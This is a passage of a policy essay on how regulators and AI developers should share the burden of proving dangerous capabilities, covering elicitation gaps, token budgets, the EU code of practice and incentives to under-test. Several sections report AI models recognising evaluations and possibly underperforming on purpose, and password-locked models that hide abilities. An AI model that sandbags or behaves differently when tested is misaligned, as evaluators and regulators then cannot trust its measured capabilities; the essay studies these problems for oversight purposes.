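The published intervals also leave out some of the uncertainty. METR treats the human completion time for each task as exact, although it sometimes comes from a few attempts or a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that including this uncertainty makes the intervals 14% wider. A systematic error in the human times could matter more. If it were as large as the normal variation between people, it would change the estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour estimate could become about 5 hours or 28. The rate at which time horizons double changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis.

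Hours are also an uneven scale for measuring AI capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a regulator set its threshold at a few minutes, models might go from well below it to well above it with very little improvement.

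### What people knew before the test

Decision-makers usually want to know how likely it is that a model is dangerous. They can't get that probability from a confidence bound, but they can calculate it with Bayes' rule if they have a starting estimate. They multiply their starting odds that M has the capability by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the test results if M has the capability divided by the probability of those results if it doesn't.

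Suppose M would succeed in 5% of attempts if it had the capability and never if it lacked it. The likelihood ratio for 60 independent failures is 0.95^60, or about 0.046, so the odds of danger fall to roughly a twentieth of their earlier value. The table shows how the answer changes with the starting estimate, with the repeated tasks described earlier, and with a capability that appears in only 1% of attempts.

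| Chance of danger before the test | After 60 independent failures, 5% success rate if dangerous | After 10 failures on each of 6 tasks, 5% rate, correlation 0.5 | After 60 independent failures, 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 4% | 6% |
| 50% | 4% | 29% | 35% |
| 90% | 29% | 79% | 83% |

Two reasonable people can therefore look at the same 60 failures and disagree about whether to release M. If M is generally poor at biology and similar models have proved harmless, a starting estimate of 10% or less seems fair. But if M scores better than expert virologists on everything else, people should probably suspect that 60 failures at one task reflect a flaw in the test.

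The likelihood ratio is only as good as the guess about how often a dangerous model would succeed. Kaur recommends measuring this by running the same test on a reference model known to have the capability, but finds that almost no developer reports the result. The ratio also depends on how often testers would wrongly report success against a harmless model. If a team of skilled testers would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and wrongly report success against 10% of harmless ones, a single failed campaign cuts the odds of danger to a ninth. If the team would wrongly report success against 85% of harmless models instead, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. A campaign counts as one attempt, however many prompts the team tried, because each prompt depended on the answers to earlier ones.

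Other evidence can be worth more than further failures. Suppose M's developer shows that it removed nearly all detailed virology from the training data, and this persuades a regulator to lower its starting estimate of the probability that M is dangerous from 50% to 10%. If a dangerous model would succeed in 1% of attempts, the developer would need 219 more independent failures to lower the estimate as much.

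## When tests do not draw out a model's full ability

A calculation based on 60 failed attempts assumes that each failure is evidence about the model, but some failures only reveal a fault in the test. SecEval, a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, limits each answer to five tokens. The service that researchers used to run OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so it returned an error message for all 2,189 questions. The scoring software searched these messages for the letters A to D, found a few, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. Once the researchers raised the limit to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%, according to *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026).

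That mistake was easy to notice because random guessing would have scored better. A poor prompt or a small budget is harder to notice because it produces a low score that looks plausible. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what somebody could get it to do with more effort or better methods. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities describes only a test configuration unless it includes how the testers elicited those capabilities.

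### Why a capable model may fail

A model may fail a virology test because it declines to answer. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether low scores reflect refusals rather than limited ability. Anthropic therefore tests "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the training that makes them refuse. For Claude Opus 4.6, it tested several versions from different points in training and found that some did better on weapons tests and others on hacking. It counted all their scores in its assessment. This is cautious because no customer could use a model that combined the best of each version.

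Supporting software can make an even bigger difference. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, in a test called CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime gave the same model better software, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Anyone relying on the first result would have badly underestimated the model.

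A model working on a long task may also stop too early. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) compares several ways of running a DeepSeek model on 21 tasks that involve exploiting software vulnerabilities. One method periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. In about 86% of its runs, at least one summary described the task as impossible, and in 97% the model repeatedly tried to stop. With another method, the same model kept making progress late in its runs and got better results at a lower average cost.

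Fine-tuning can recover abilities that prompting misses. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues showed this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them without the password. A few good examples were often enough to restore the hidden ability. This is encouraging for testers who are allowed to fine-tune a model, but someone who downloads its weights can fine-tune it too.

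People also find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such gains as the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques they surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than twentyfold. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar range of five to twenty times in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. A gain of that size would make Model M, trained with 2×10^25 operations, perform like a model trained with between 10^26 and 4×10^26. These are gains on particular benchmarks, though, and may not carry over to a dangerous task.

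### How scores rise with the test budget

Davidson and Greenblatt studied models that could make little use of a long run. Newer models can work on a task for millions of tokens, so the token budget now has a large effect on the score. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes private hacking tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, an average run cost about $10 and no run cost more than $60.

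The token budget also changes estimates of a model's time horizon. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, while METR's estimates use 50%. For the best current models, the horizon rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain because AISI had only six tasks that take people eight hours or more. Still, the larger budget would move a model across almost any threshold between those figures.

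AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on two simulated networks and found performance gains of up to 59% when the token budget rose from 10 million to 100 million. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get these gains, so an attacker with little skill could get them too.

The effect varies a lot between subject areas. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They gave each model ten runs at every task, let it submit many answers, and summarised the model's earlier work when the record grew too long. In half of the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. The table compares the models' average results under the usual published budget and under theirs.

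| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
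| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are unsurprising, because the usual budgets were already large and the researchers raised them less than twofold. HealthBench is better evidence that extra tokens sometimes don't help, since a budget 625 times larger barely changed the score. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models.

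Extra compute seems to help most when a model can check its own work, as it can in hacking by running an exploit. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting more answers added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the model which were right, but only 9 when they did not. Even the 9-point gain overstates the practical benefit, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, and a real user, such as a novice with several virology protocols, might not know which one to choose. Larger token budgets will therefore probably reveal less hidden ability in biology than in hacking, although better tools or fine-tuning might still reveal a lot there.

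Even within cybersecurity, spending more doesn't always raise scores. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised success on a benchmark of attacks, but on a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score and cost less than some runs that scored lower. A regulator should therefore not assume that every model with a low score could score much higher.

AISI also finds that newer models gain more from extra compute. Tests with a budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore understate the ability of this year's. The hacking ability of the best models appears to have grown about 60% faster over the past year when measured with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

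### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from tests and ordinary use. For a random pair with one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

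Developers have found the same thing in their own tests. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models recognise tests. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that there is no settled way to measure this.

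A model's recognition that it is being tested matters most in tests of behaviour, such as tests of whether it will deceive its user. Recognition need not affect tests of ability, because a model that recognises a test can still do its best. But the model might instead deliberately perform below its ability, and the EU's code of practice requires developers to minimise this risk. Researchers can check whether recognition affects the results by suppressing the internal activity associated with it and running the test again. Anthropic included biology questions in an experiment of this kind with Claude Opus 4.6.

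Faulty tests can also make a model look too capable, for instance if it finds the answers online. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions when several copies of Opus 4.6 worked together on BrowseComp, a test of web research. When Anthropic reran those problems without the leaked answers, the model still solved eight, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Although the correction was small here, a developer accused of having a dangerous model should be able to object that a test overstated the model's ability.

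### Whether any test can set an upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might still succeed with a better prompt, new software or further training. Testers have no principled way to tell how close they came to the best method. A model that has most of the skills a task requires might also learn the missing ones from information in the prompt.

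This argument is right about a bound that covers every possible method. Its other conclusion, that a failure is not on its own strong evidence that a capability is absent, depends on who was testing. A failure is much stronger evidence if the same team has succeeded with models known to have the capability.

The best reply is for a developer to make a narrower claim, such as that a stated class of attackers, with a stated amount of money and time, could not get dangerous help from its model. Barnett and Thiergart largely accept this for misuse, where testers need to consider only the abilities that people can draw out. They think such a claim is possible in principle if testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they doubt that current tests meet this condition.

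Some developers already plan for elicitation that reflects the resources of the attackers in each threat scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one such framework, gives this part of it a score of 75%, and calls for more detail on those resources. The EU's code of practice gives this kind of detail for the theft of model weights. It describes attackers equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. A regulator could be just as precise about the attackers that a capability test must match.

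Testers can't spend several months on every model, but they have some advantages over attackers. They can use a version that doesn't refuse, fine-tune it and ask the people who built it for help. These advantages largely disappear once a developer publishes the weights or a thief steals them. Testers are more likely to match what an amateur could get from the model than what a state could, although a state with its own weapons laboratories may have less need of the model.

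Testers can sometimes estimate a model's success rate at a stated budget by extrapolating from smaller runs. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its hacking tasks. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the model would succeed about 48% of the time with 500 million tokens. At AISI's average cost, that run would come to about $100, which an amateur could easily afford. The trend must flatten eventually, but testers who stop at 50 million tokens cannot tell where.

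The reply is much weaker for a model that might act on its own, because limits on attackers' spending don't restrict what the model could do without them. Barnett and Thiergart point out that such a model could use abilities that no human tester had found.

### What weak testing does to each rule

Suppose that Model M, if it has the capability, would succeed in 5% of attempts with 50 million tokens but only 0.5% with 2 million. A decision-maker who initially gives M a 50% chance of having the capability should lower that estimate to about 4% after 60 independent failures with the larger budget, but only to about 43% after 60 with the smaller one. At AISI's average cost for hacking tests, the 60 longer runs would cost about $600. The developer might still choose the shorter runs, because the published result would be 60 failures either way.

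If regulators must prove danger, this choice benefits the developer, because its test finds nothing and the regulator has no evidence against M. Requiring the developer to produce test results doesn't help much unless the requirement also covers how the developer elicited M's abilities.

Weak tests can help a developer that has to prove its model lacks a capability, because the developer needs the model to fail and poor elicitation easily produces failures. If the developer repeats a bad test 3,000 times without a success, the usual formula gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the model's success rate, which looks reassuring. Requiring proof of absence therefore rewards weak tests unless the developer must also show that a capable model would probably have passed them.

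A weak test doesn't change how much compute was used to train M, but it can matter when the developer tries to rebut a presumption based on compute. In the EU, M's developer would want low scores on general benchmarks to show that M is behind the leading models. But customers prefer high scores, and anyone with access to M can run public benchmarks. A developer can more easily get away with weak tests of dangerous capabilities, because customers rarely ask about them, but these tests matter less to the EU presumption.

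When safeguards apply unless a capability can be ruled out, the effect of weak testing depends on what counts as ruling it out. If low scores are enough, weak testing removes the safeguards. If the developer must also explain why the scores are reassuring, as Anthropic had to under the policy it applied to Claude Opus 4, the safeguards stay in place. A developer could then skip the expensive tests and accept the safeguards. That is sensible if the safeguards are mild, and it protects the public while the capability remains uncertain.

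### What the EU's code requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods and minimise the risk of under-elicitation. They must also match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in each risk scenario, and the tools and software that customers are likely to use with the model. The code's examples of suitable methods include prompting, fine-tuning and adjusting the compute available during a test.

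Under the code, testers must also have enough compute for long runs and repeated tests, and enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. Where appropriate, they must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests, so a shorter period isn't necessarily a breach. SecureBio had 15 business days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and completing its final report, counting both dates.

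The main weakness is that the code doesn't define "state-of-the-art" with a number. A developer and the Commission could disagree about whether 5 million tokens were enough, and the code would not resolve it. The code does require developers to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations for at least ten years, so the Commission could check what they did.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers with these requirements and found that public reporting was poor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their elicitation methods, but the institute found no mention of any from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Developers may do more than they publish, but outsiders cannot credit them for work they don't know about.

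The code also lets a developer skip an outside evaluation if its model resembles one already judged acceptable and scores no higher on any relevant lightweight benchmark. The developer must leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. The margin is important because a model with a lower overall score might still be better at the one task that matters. AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

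### How to discourage weak tests

A regulator could set a minimum effort that testers must make to draw out a model's ability. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as its budget grows. McFadyen and colleagues call a score's remaining growth weak if a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point. By that measure, all ten models they examined on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. If a rule required scores to level off, those tests would be inconclusive, and whoever bore the burden of persuasion would have to test further or lose.

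Scores can also level off before a model reaches the limit of its ability. In *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, the model that kept judging tasks impossible made little progress late in its runs, but running it a different way still produced gains. A minimum standard should therefore require testers to try several methods as well as a large budget. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that testers record every setting they try and use separate questions for developing the method and measuring the final result. Otherwise, they may find a prompt that works only on the questions they used to develop it.

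Regulators can allow for ability that tests miss by setting a margin below the capability threshold, as the first draft of SB 1047 tried to do. Suppose a regulator worries about models that can complete ten-hour hacking tasks, but developers test them with only 2.5 million tokens. AISI's estimates for the best models differ by a factor of seven between that budget and 50 million tokens, so extra safeguards should apply once a model can complete tasks of about an hour and a half in the developer's tests. This would cause many false alarms among models that gain little from a larger budget. A developer that tested with 50 million tokens could reasonably be given a smaller margin, which would reward the extra work.

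An outside team can catch mistakes the developer missed if it does more than repeat the developer's method. It should be able to choose its own prompts and software, and fine-tune a version of the model that does not refuse. Fine-tuning has limits, because testers need examples to train the model on. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody has examples of an undiscovered type of attack.

When a party withholds good evidence, a court can also draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the evidence would have counted against that party. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and kept them. The goldsmith would not produce the stones in court, so the judge told the jury to assume that they were of the finest quality. Similarly, if a developer could have run a proper test and did not, a regulator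 could assume that the test would have gone badly for the developer.

An adverse inference would be most useful where the regulator has to prove danger, because weak testing otherwise leaves the regulator with no evidence. Where the developer has to prove the absence of danger, the regulator can reject an inadequate test. In either case, the inference is fair only if the developer knew what standard the test had to meet and could have met it. If nobody knows how to run an experiment, it would be unreasonable to infer danger because a company had not run it.

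The EU's code includes a much weaker version. If a developer cannot find a qualified outside evaluator despite searching early, it must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. That is sensible when suitable evaluators are scarce, but the developer decides how much weight to give the uncertainty, whereas in court the judge or jury would.

Finally, a negative finding could have an expiry date. The model in the earlier example succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens. If token prices fell tenfold, the same attacker could afford 500 million, and on AISI's trend the success rate would rise to about 48% without any change to the model. A finding based on what an attacker can afford should therefore lapse when prices fall far enough, or after a fixed period if nobody is tracking prices.

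The finding should also cover only the version that the testers examined. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI tested about a month after the model's launch, completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The EU's code requires developers to keep assessing a model throughout its life, with lighter tests at points that may depend on changes in its tools or available compute. If a model that served as a safe point of comparison loses that status, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. That seems long, given that a new version can solve a previously unsolved test within weeks.

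## Who can produce the evidence, and what the burden leads them to do

Developers can get away with weak tests largely because nobody else can run better ones. A developer holds its model's weights, the records of its training and the results it chose not to publish, and it usually has far more computing power than a regulator. In many court disputes, one side has most of the evidence, and economists have studied when that side should have to produce it.

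### The cheaper source of evidence

*Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) treats the burden of production as a way to keep litigation cheap. In its model, both sides know what the evidence would show, so the side with the burden presents it only if it helps them, and the other side never needs to spend anything. The expected cost of giving a side the burden is what that side would pay to present the evidence, multiplied by the chance that the evidence supports them. A court should give the burden to the side with the lower expected cost.

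Hay and Spier think this explains several familiar rules. If a creditor sues a debtor who has already paid, the debtor must prove the payment, because he can easily produce a receipt. In US Tax Court, taxpayers generally have to bring evidence about their own finances, even though the government is making the claim.

Like the taxpayer, an AI developer has easy access to the evidence, but that doesn't always justify giving it the burden of proof. Suppose a developer could show for $1 million that its model lacks a dangerous capability, while a regulator would need $5 million to show that a model has one. The table applies these invented costs to the 60 models from the earlier compute example, ten of which were dangerous.

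| Models | Chance that a model is dangerous | Expected cost per model if the regulator has the burden | Expected cost per model if the developer has the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 | 17% | $0.83 million | $0.83 million |
| 18 above the compute threshold | 44% | $2.22 million | $0.56 million |
| 42 below the compute threshold | 5% | $0.24 million | $0.95 million |

On these figures, developers should produce the evidence for models above the threshold, and the regulator should produce it for models below. Most models below the threshold are harmless, so the regulator would rarely have a case to present. The EU divides the burden in much the same way, and the effort this saves is a reasonable argument for its compute presumption, even though compute predicts danger imperfectly.

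But real regulators don't know in advance which models are dangerous, so they would have to spend $5 million investigating each one. Hay and Spier similarly argue that a court that investigates for itself must gather the evidence whatever it shows. A developer may not know whether its model is dangerous either, but it can find out for $1 million. This favours making developers bring the evidence even below the threshold, at least for models that somebody has reason to investigate.

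A right to demand the developer's documents only partly solves the problem. Someone who doesn't know which files matter may ask for all of them and then have to pay people to read them.

### Making silence expensive

In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described a "penalty default", a rule that the better-informed party dislikes and can escape by disclosing what it knows. Their main example was *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits, because the carrier had no reason to expect them. A miller who would lose a lot from a delay therefore has a reason to say so beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care and charge more.

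A regulator could treat a model as dangerous unless its developer submits adequate tests. Developers with reassuring results would submit them, and officials would suspect those that stayed silent. Hay and Spier show that a court can rationally draw an adverse inference from a party's silence if it knows that the party has perfectly reliable evidence.

Evidence about AI models is rarely that reliable, so a silent developer may have a bad result, an ambiguous one or none at all. Adler also argues in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* that a party may conceal information despite a penalty default, because nobody knows in advance how large the losses from a broken contract will be. An AI developer might conceal a bad result for a simpler reason. If safeguards would cost it $10 million, but publishing an alarming result would cost $50 million in lost sales and lawsuits, it will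 accept the safeguards and say nothing. The safeguards may protect the public from that model, but other developers learn nothing they could apply to their own models.

The main objection to relying on the informed party is that it has a stake in the outcome. Hay and Spier assume that a court sees either all the evidence or none of it, because an opponent would expose a selective account by supplying the rest. A regulator can't supply evidence that only the developer has, so a developer that ran ten tests could submit only the four that went well.

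### How well companies' reports support their claims

Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025) compared the conclusions that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic drew about their models with the results they published. His main complaint was that the companies rarely explained how the results supported the conclusions.

OpenAI, for example, reported results from four biology tests of its o3 model. The model did so well on one that OpenAI thought the test was losing its value, and o3 matched or beat experts on the other three. OpenAI still described its models as only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, without explaining why these scores didn't mean that o3 could already do so. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice biology tests but did not compare them with human scores. OpenAI's Deep Research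 solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, but OpenAI didn't say what score would have worried it.

Anthropic wrote, when discussing Claude Sonnet 3.7, that one biology benchmark could no longer be used to rule out a capability. When it released Claude 4, it reported that the new models scored below the threshold on this benchmark and did not mention its earlier judgement.

Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, though it had scored 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

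Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked the elicitation examples, so they show that a published score can be far too low but not how often this happens. He accepts that the companies may have had good reasons for some of their choices. His complaint about missing explanations is stronger, because he examined each company's main claims about biology and hacking. Only Google DeepMind's hacking results seemed low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right, and even there the company hadn't stated its threshold.

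Outside evaluators' reports have gaps too. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM and recommended more transparency.

Stein-Perlman does not appear to have repeated his review in 2026. Some reports have improved since that review. In its account of Mythos 5.1, for instance, Anthropic explained why it doubted the grading of one of its own biology tests. But Martino Lena (2026) complains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* that the developer still largely decides what needs explaining. When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model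 could have done the task. This choice was cautious, and OpenAI disclosed it. But a developer that counted refusals as failures could publish a much lower score from the same answers, and readers could not tell from either score alone how refusals had been counted.

### What the EU can find out for itself

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the legal power to check what developers tell it. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can request information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluations, and require a developer to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The office can now fine a developer for withholding documents or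 access.

The office still regards informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool and says it will, if anything, hold more of them. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information to dozens of companies on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* says the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The office also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their duties to evaluate those models and reduce the risks, according to Mätzler.

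The unit that evaluates models, which has to read the answers, had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is about one person for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI had listed above the EU's compute threshold by mid-2025, and developers have released more since. Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to raise the number of staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Even 160 people could not repeat every developer's tests, but they could check the most important ones.

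The office can also get evidence from people who know a lot about a model and have less reason to protect it. Mätzler describes a new tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. An employee who knows that a team discarded a bad result could save inspectors months of searching. But whistleblowing depends on someone willing to risk their career, so it is a poor substitute for routine access.

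The AI Office is considering a more regular arrangement called embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer for an extended period with the same access as an employee. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November invites experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on whether these evaluators should see training data, internal models and incident records, and when a developer may delay or redact what the evaluators publish.

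In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers start now with continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for escalating concerns. Their priorities are how a company monitors its own AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models are aligned, meaning roughly that they pursue the goals their developers intend. These priorities concern a developer's own use of its models more than the help a model might give a novice. But an evaluator with the access needed for these assessments could also find out which capability tests the developer ran and which it left out of its report.

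### Voluntary access in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute has considerable technical expertise, but developers can deny it access to a model. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic gave it no access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Both decisions may have been sensible, but a regulator that needs evidence by a certain date can't depend on a developer's changing preferences.

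The US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began its work with voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. The executive order of June 2026 also asks developers to provide access voluntarily. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market. A developer that expects such treatment has a strong reason to cooperate with voluntary testing, but also a reason to worry about how officials will use the results.

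### When it pays not to test

A developer is more likely to test if it would benefit from a good result. Where regulators must prove danger, a good result brings little benefit because the developer is already allowed to sell the model. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a thorough test would reveal a dangerous capability, and that the resulting duties would cost $20 million. Testing then has an expected cost of $4 million plus the price of the test. The developer may test anyway because it cares about safety or wants to reassure customers. But a rule that imposes duties only on developers who know about a danger rewards ignorance, so regulators should require the test whether or not anyone suspects a problem.

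Developers who must prove that a capability is absent can't release a model without evidence, but they may still prefer a shallow test. Suppose a cheap test detects 30% of dangerous models and a thorough one detects 90%, and neither fails a harmless model. A developer that thinks its model is as likely as not to be dangerous would expect an 85% chance of passing the cheap test and a 55% chance of passing the thorough one. If the regulator accepts either, a developer that chooses the thorough test pays more for a lower chance of release. A conscientious developer might still choose it, but would risk losing sales to less careful competitors.

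If a rule requires safeguards unless the capability can be ruled out, a developer saves money by testing only if the test is likely enough to show that they aren't needed. Suppose safeguards cost $10 million and a laboratory trial costs $1.9 million, as METR's figures suggest. The trial is worth its cost if it has more than a 19% chance of ruling the capability out. That may be true of a model that is mediocre at biology, but probably not of one like Mythos 5.1. Developers would run the fewest trials on the models that most need them. The safeguards make this less dangerous, but governments may have to require or pay for these trials if they want to know what the models can do.

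An unclear standard can lead to too much testing. If a launch is worth $100 million and one more test, costing $1 million, would raise the chance of approval by two percentage points, the developer gains $1 million on average after paying for the test, even if reviewers learn almost nothing from it. In June 2026 Anthropic had no published account of what it had to prove to the Commerce Department, so it had a reason to gather evidence on every point that might matter. Unnecessary tests also occupy skilled evaluators, who are already scarce. If the standard is so vague that no test seems likely to help, a developer may stop gathering evidence and hire lobbyists instead.

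### Small developers and open weights

A laboratory trial costs about the same no matter who trained the model. At $1.9 million, it would add about 5% to the cost of a $40 million training run but almost quadruple the cost of a university project with a budget of $700,000. Requiring every developer to produce this evidence would therefore stop many small developers from releasing anything, including models that nobody seriously thinks are dangerous.

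Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), writing for the Commission's research centre, recommend reserving the costly evaluations for models that reach a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This is sensible, but someone must first run cheap tests to identify which models qualify. A regulator could run those tests itself for small developers, which would also prevent them from choosing easy tests. Specialised biological models would need their own tests, since a poor score on general questions is weak evidence of what they can do with proteins.

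Developers that publish their weights give up much of their advantage in producing evidence. A university can then test and fine-tune the model without asking permission, and a regulator's costs fall sharply. This is a good reason to let outsiders share the work of gathering evidence. But they would gather it after publication, when nobody can recall the weights. A developer could instead give the weights to several outside teams for a few months before publishing them. The training records would stay private unless the developer shared those too.

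*AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, warned in a July 2026 open letter that restricting open-weight models would concentrate AI capability in too few hands. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing restrictions because it sells chips to people who run such models. The concern is still reasonable, and it is a reason not to make small developers pay for large trials, but it is a much weaker objection to asking a company worth hundreds of billions to test a model thoroughly before publishing it.

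### Developers bring the evidence and someone else judges it

The developer's easy access to evidence is a reason to make it produce the evidence, but not to let it decide what the evidence means. In the safety cases that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case and someone else reviews it. The reviewer can be the regulator. This arrangement works with any of the four positions on the burden of persuasion, because it settles only who must produce the evidence and who must assess it.

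The reviewer's independence depends partly on who pays for the review. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and on their financial, managerial and operational independence from developers. These scores would help exclude a consultancy that earns most of its income from one developer. But a developer that can choose among several well-scored evaluators may still pick the most lenient. The regulator could avoid this by charging the developer a fee and choosing the evaluator itself. The Commission can already appoint independent experts for its own evaluations, and its *Call for participants* (June 2026) treats these experts separately from evaluators that developers hire.

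A judge also needs to know where the developer had a choice. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's life where developers make judgements that science alone cannot settle. Developers would have to report what they decided at each point and why, but would remain free to choose. Officials could then see when one company counts refusals as successes and another counts them as failures, and ask for an explanation before comparing their scores.

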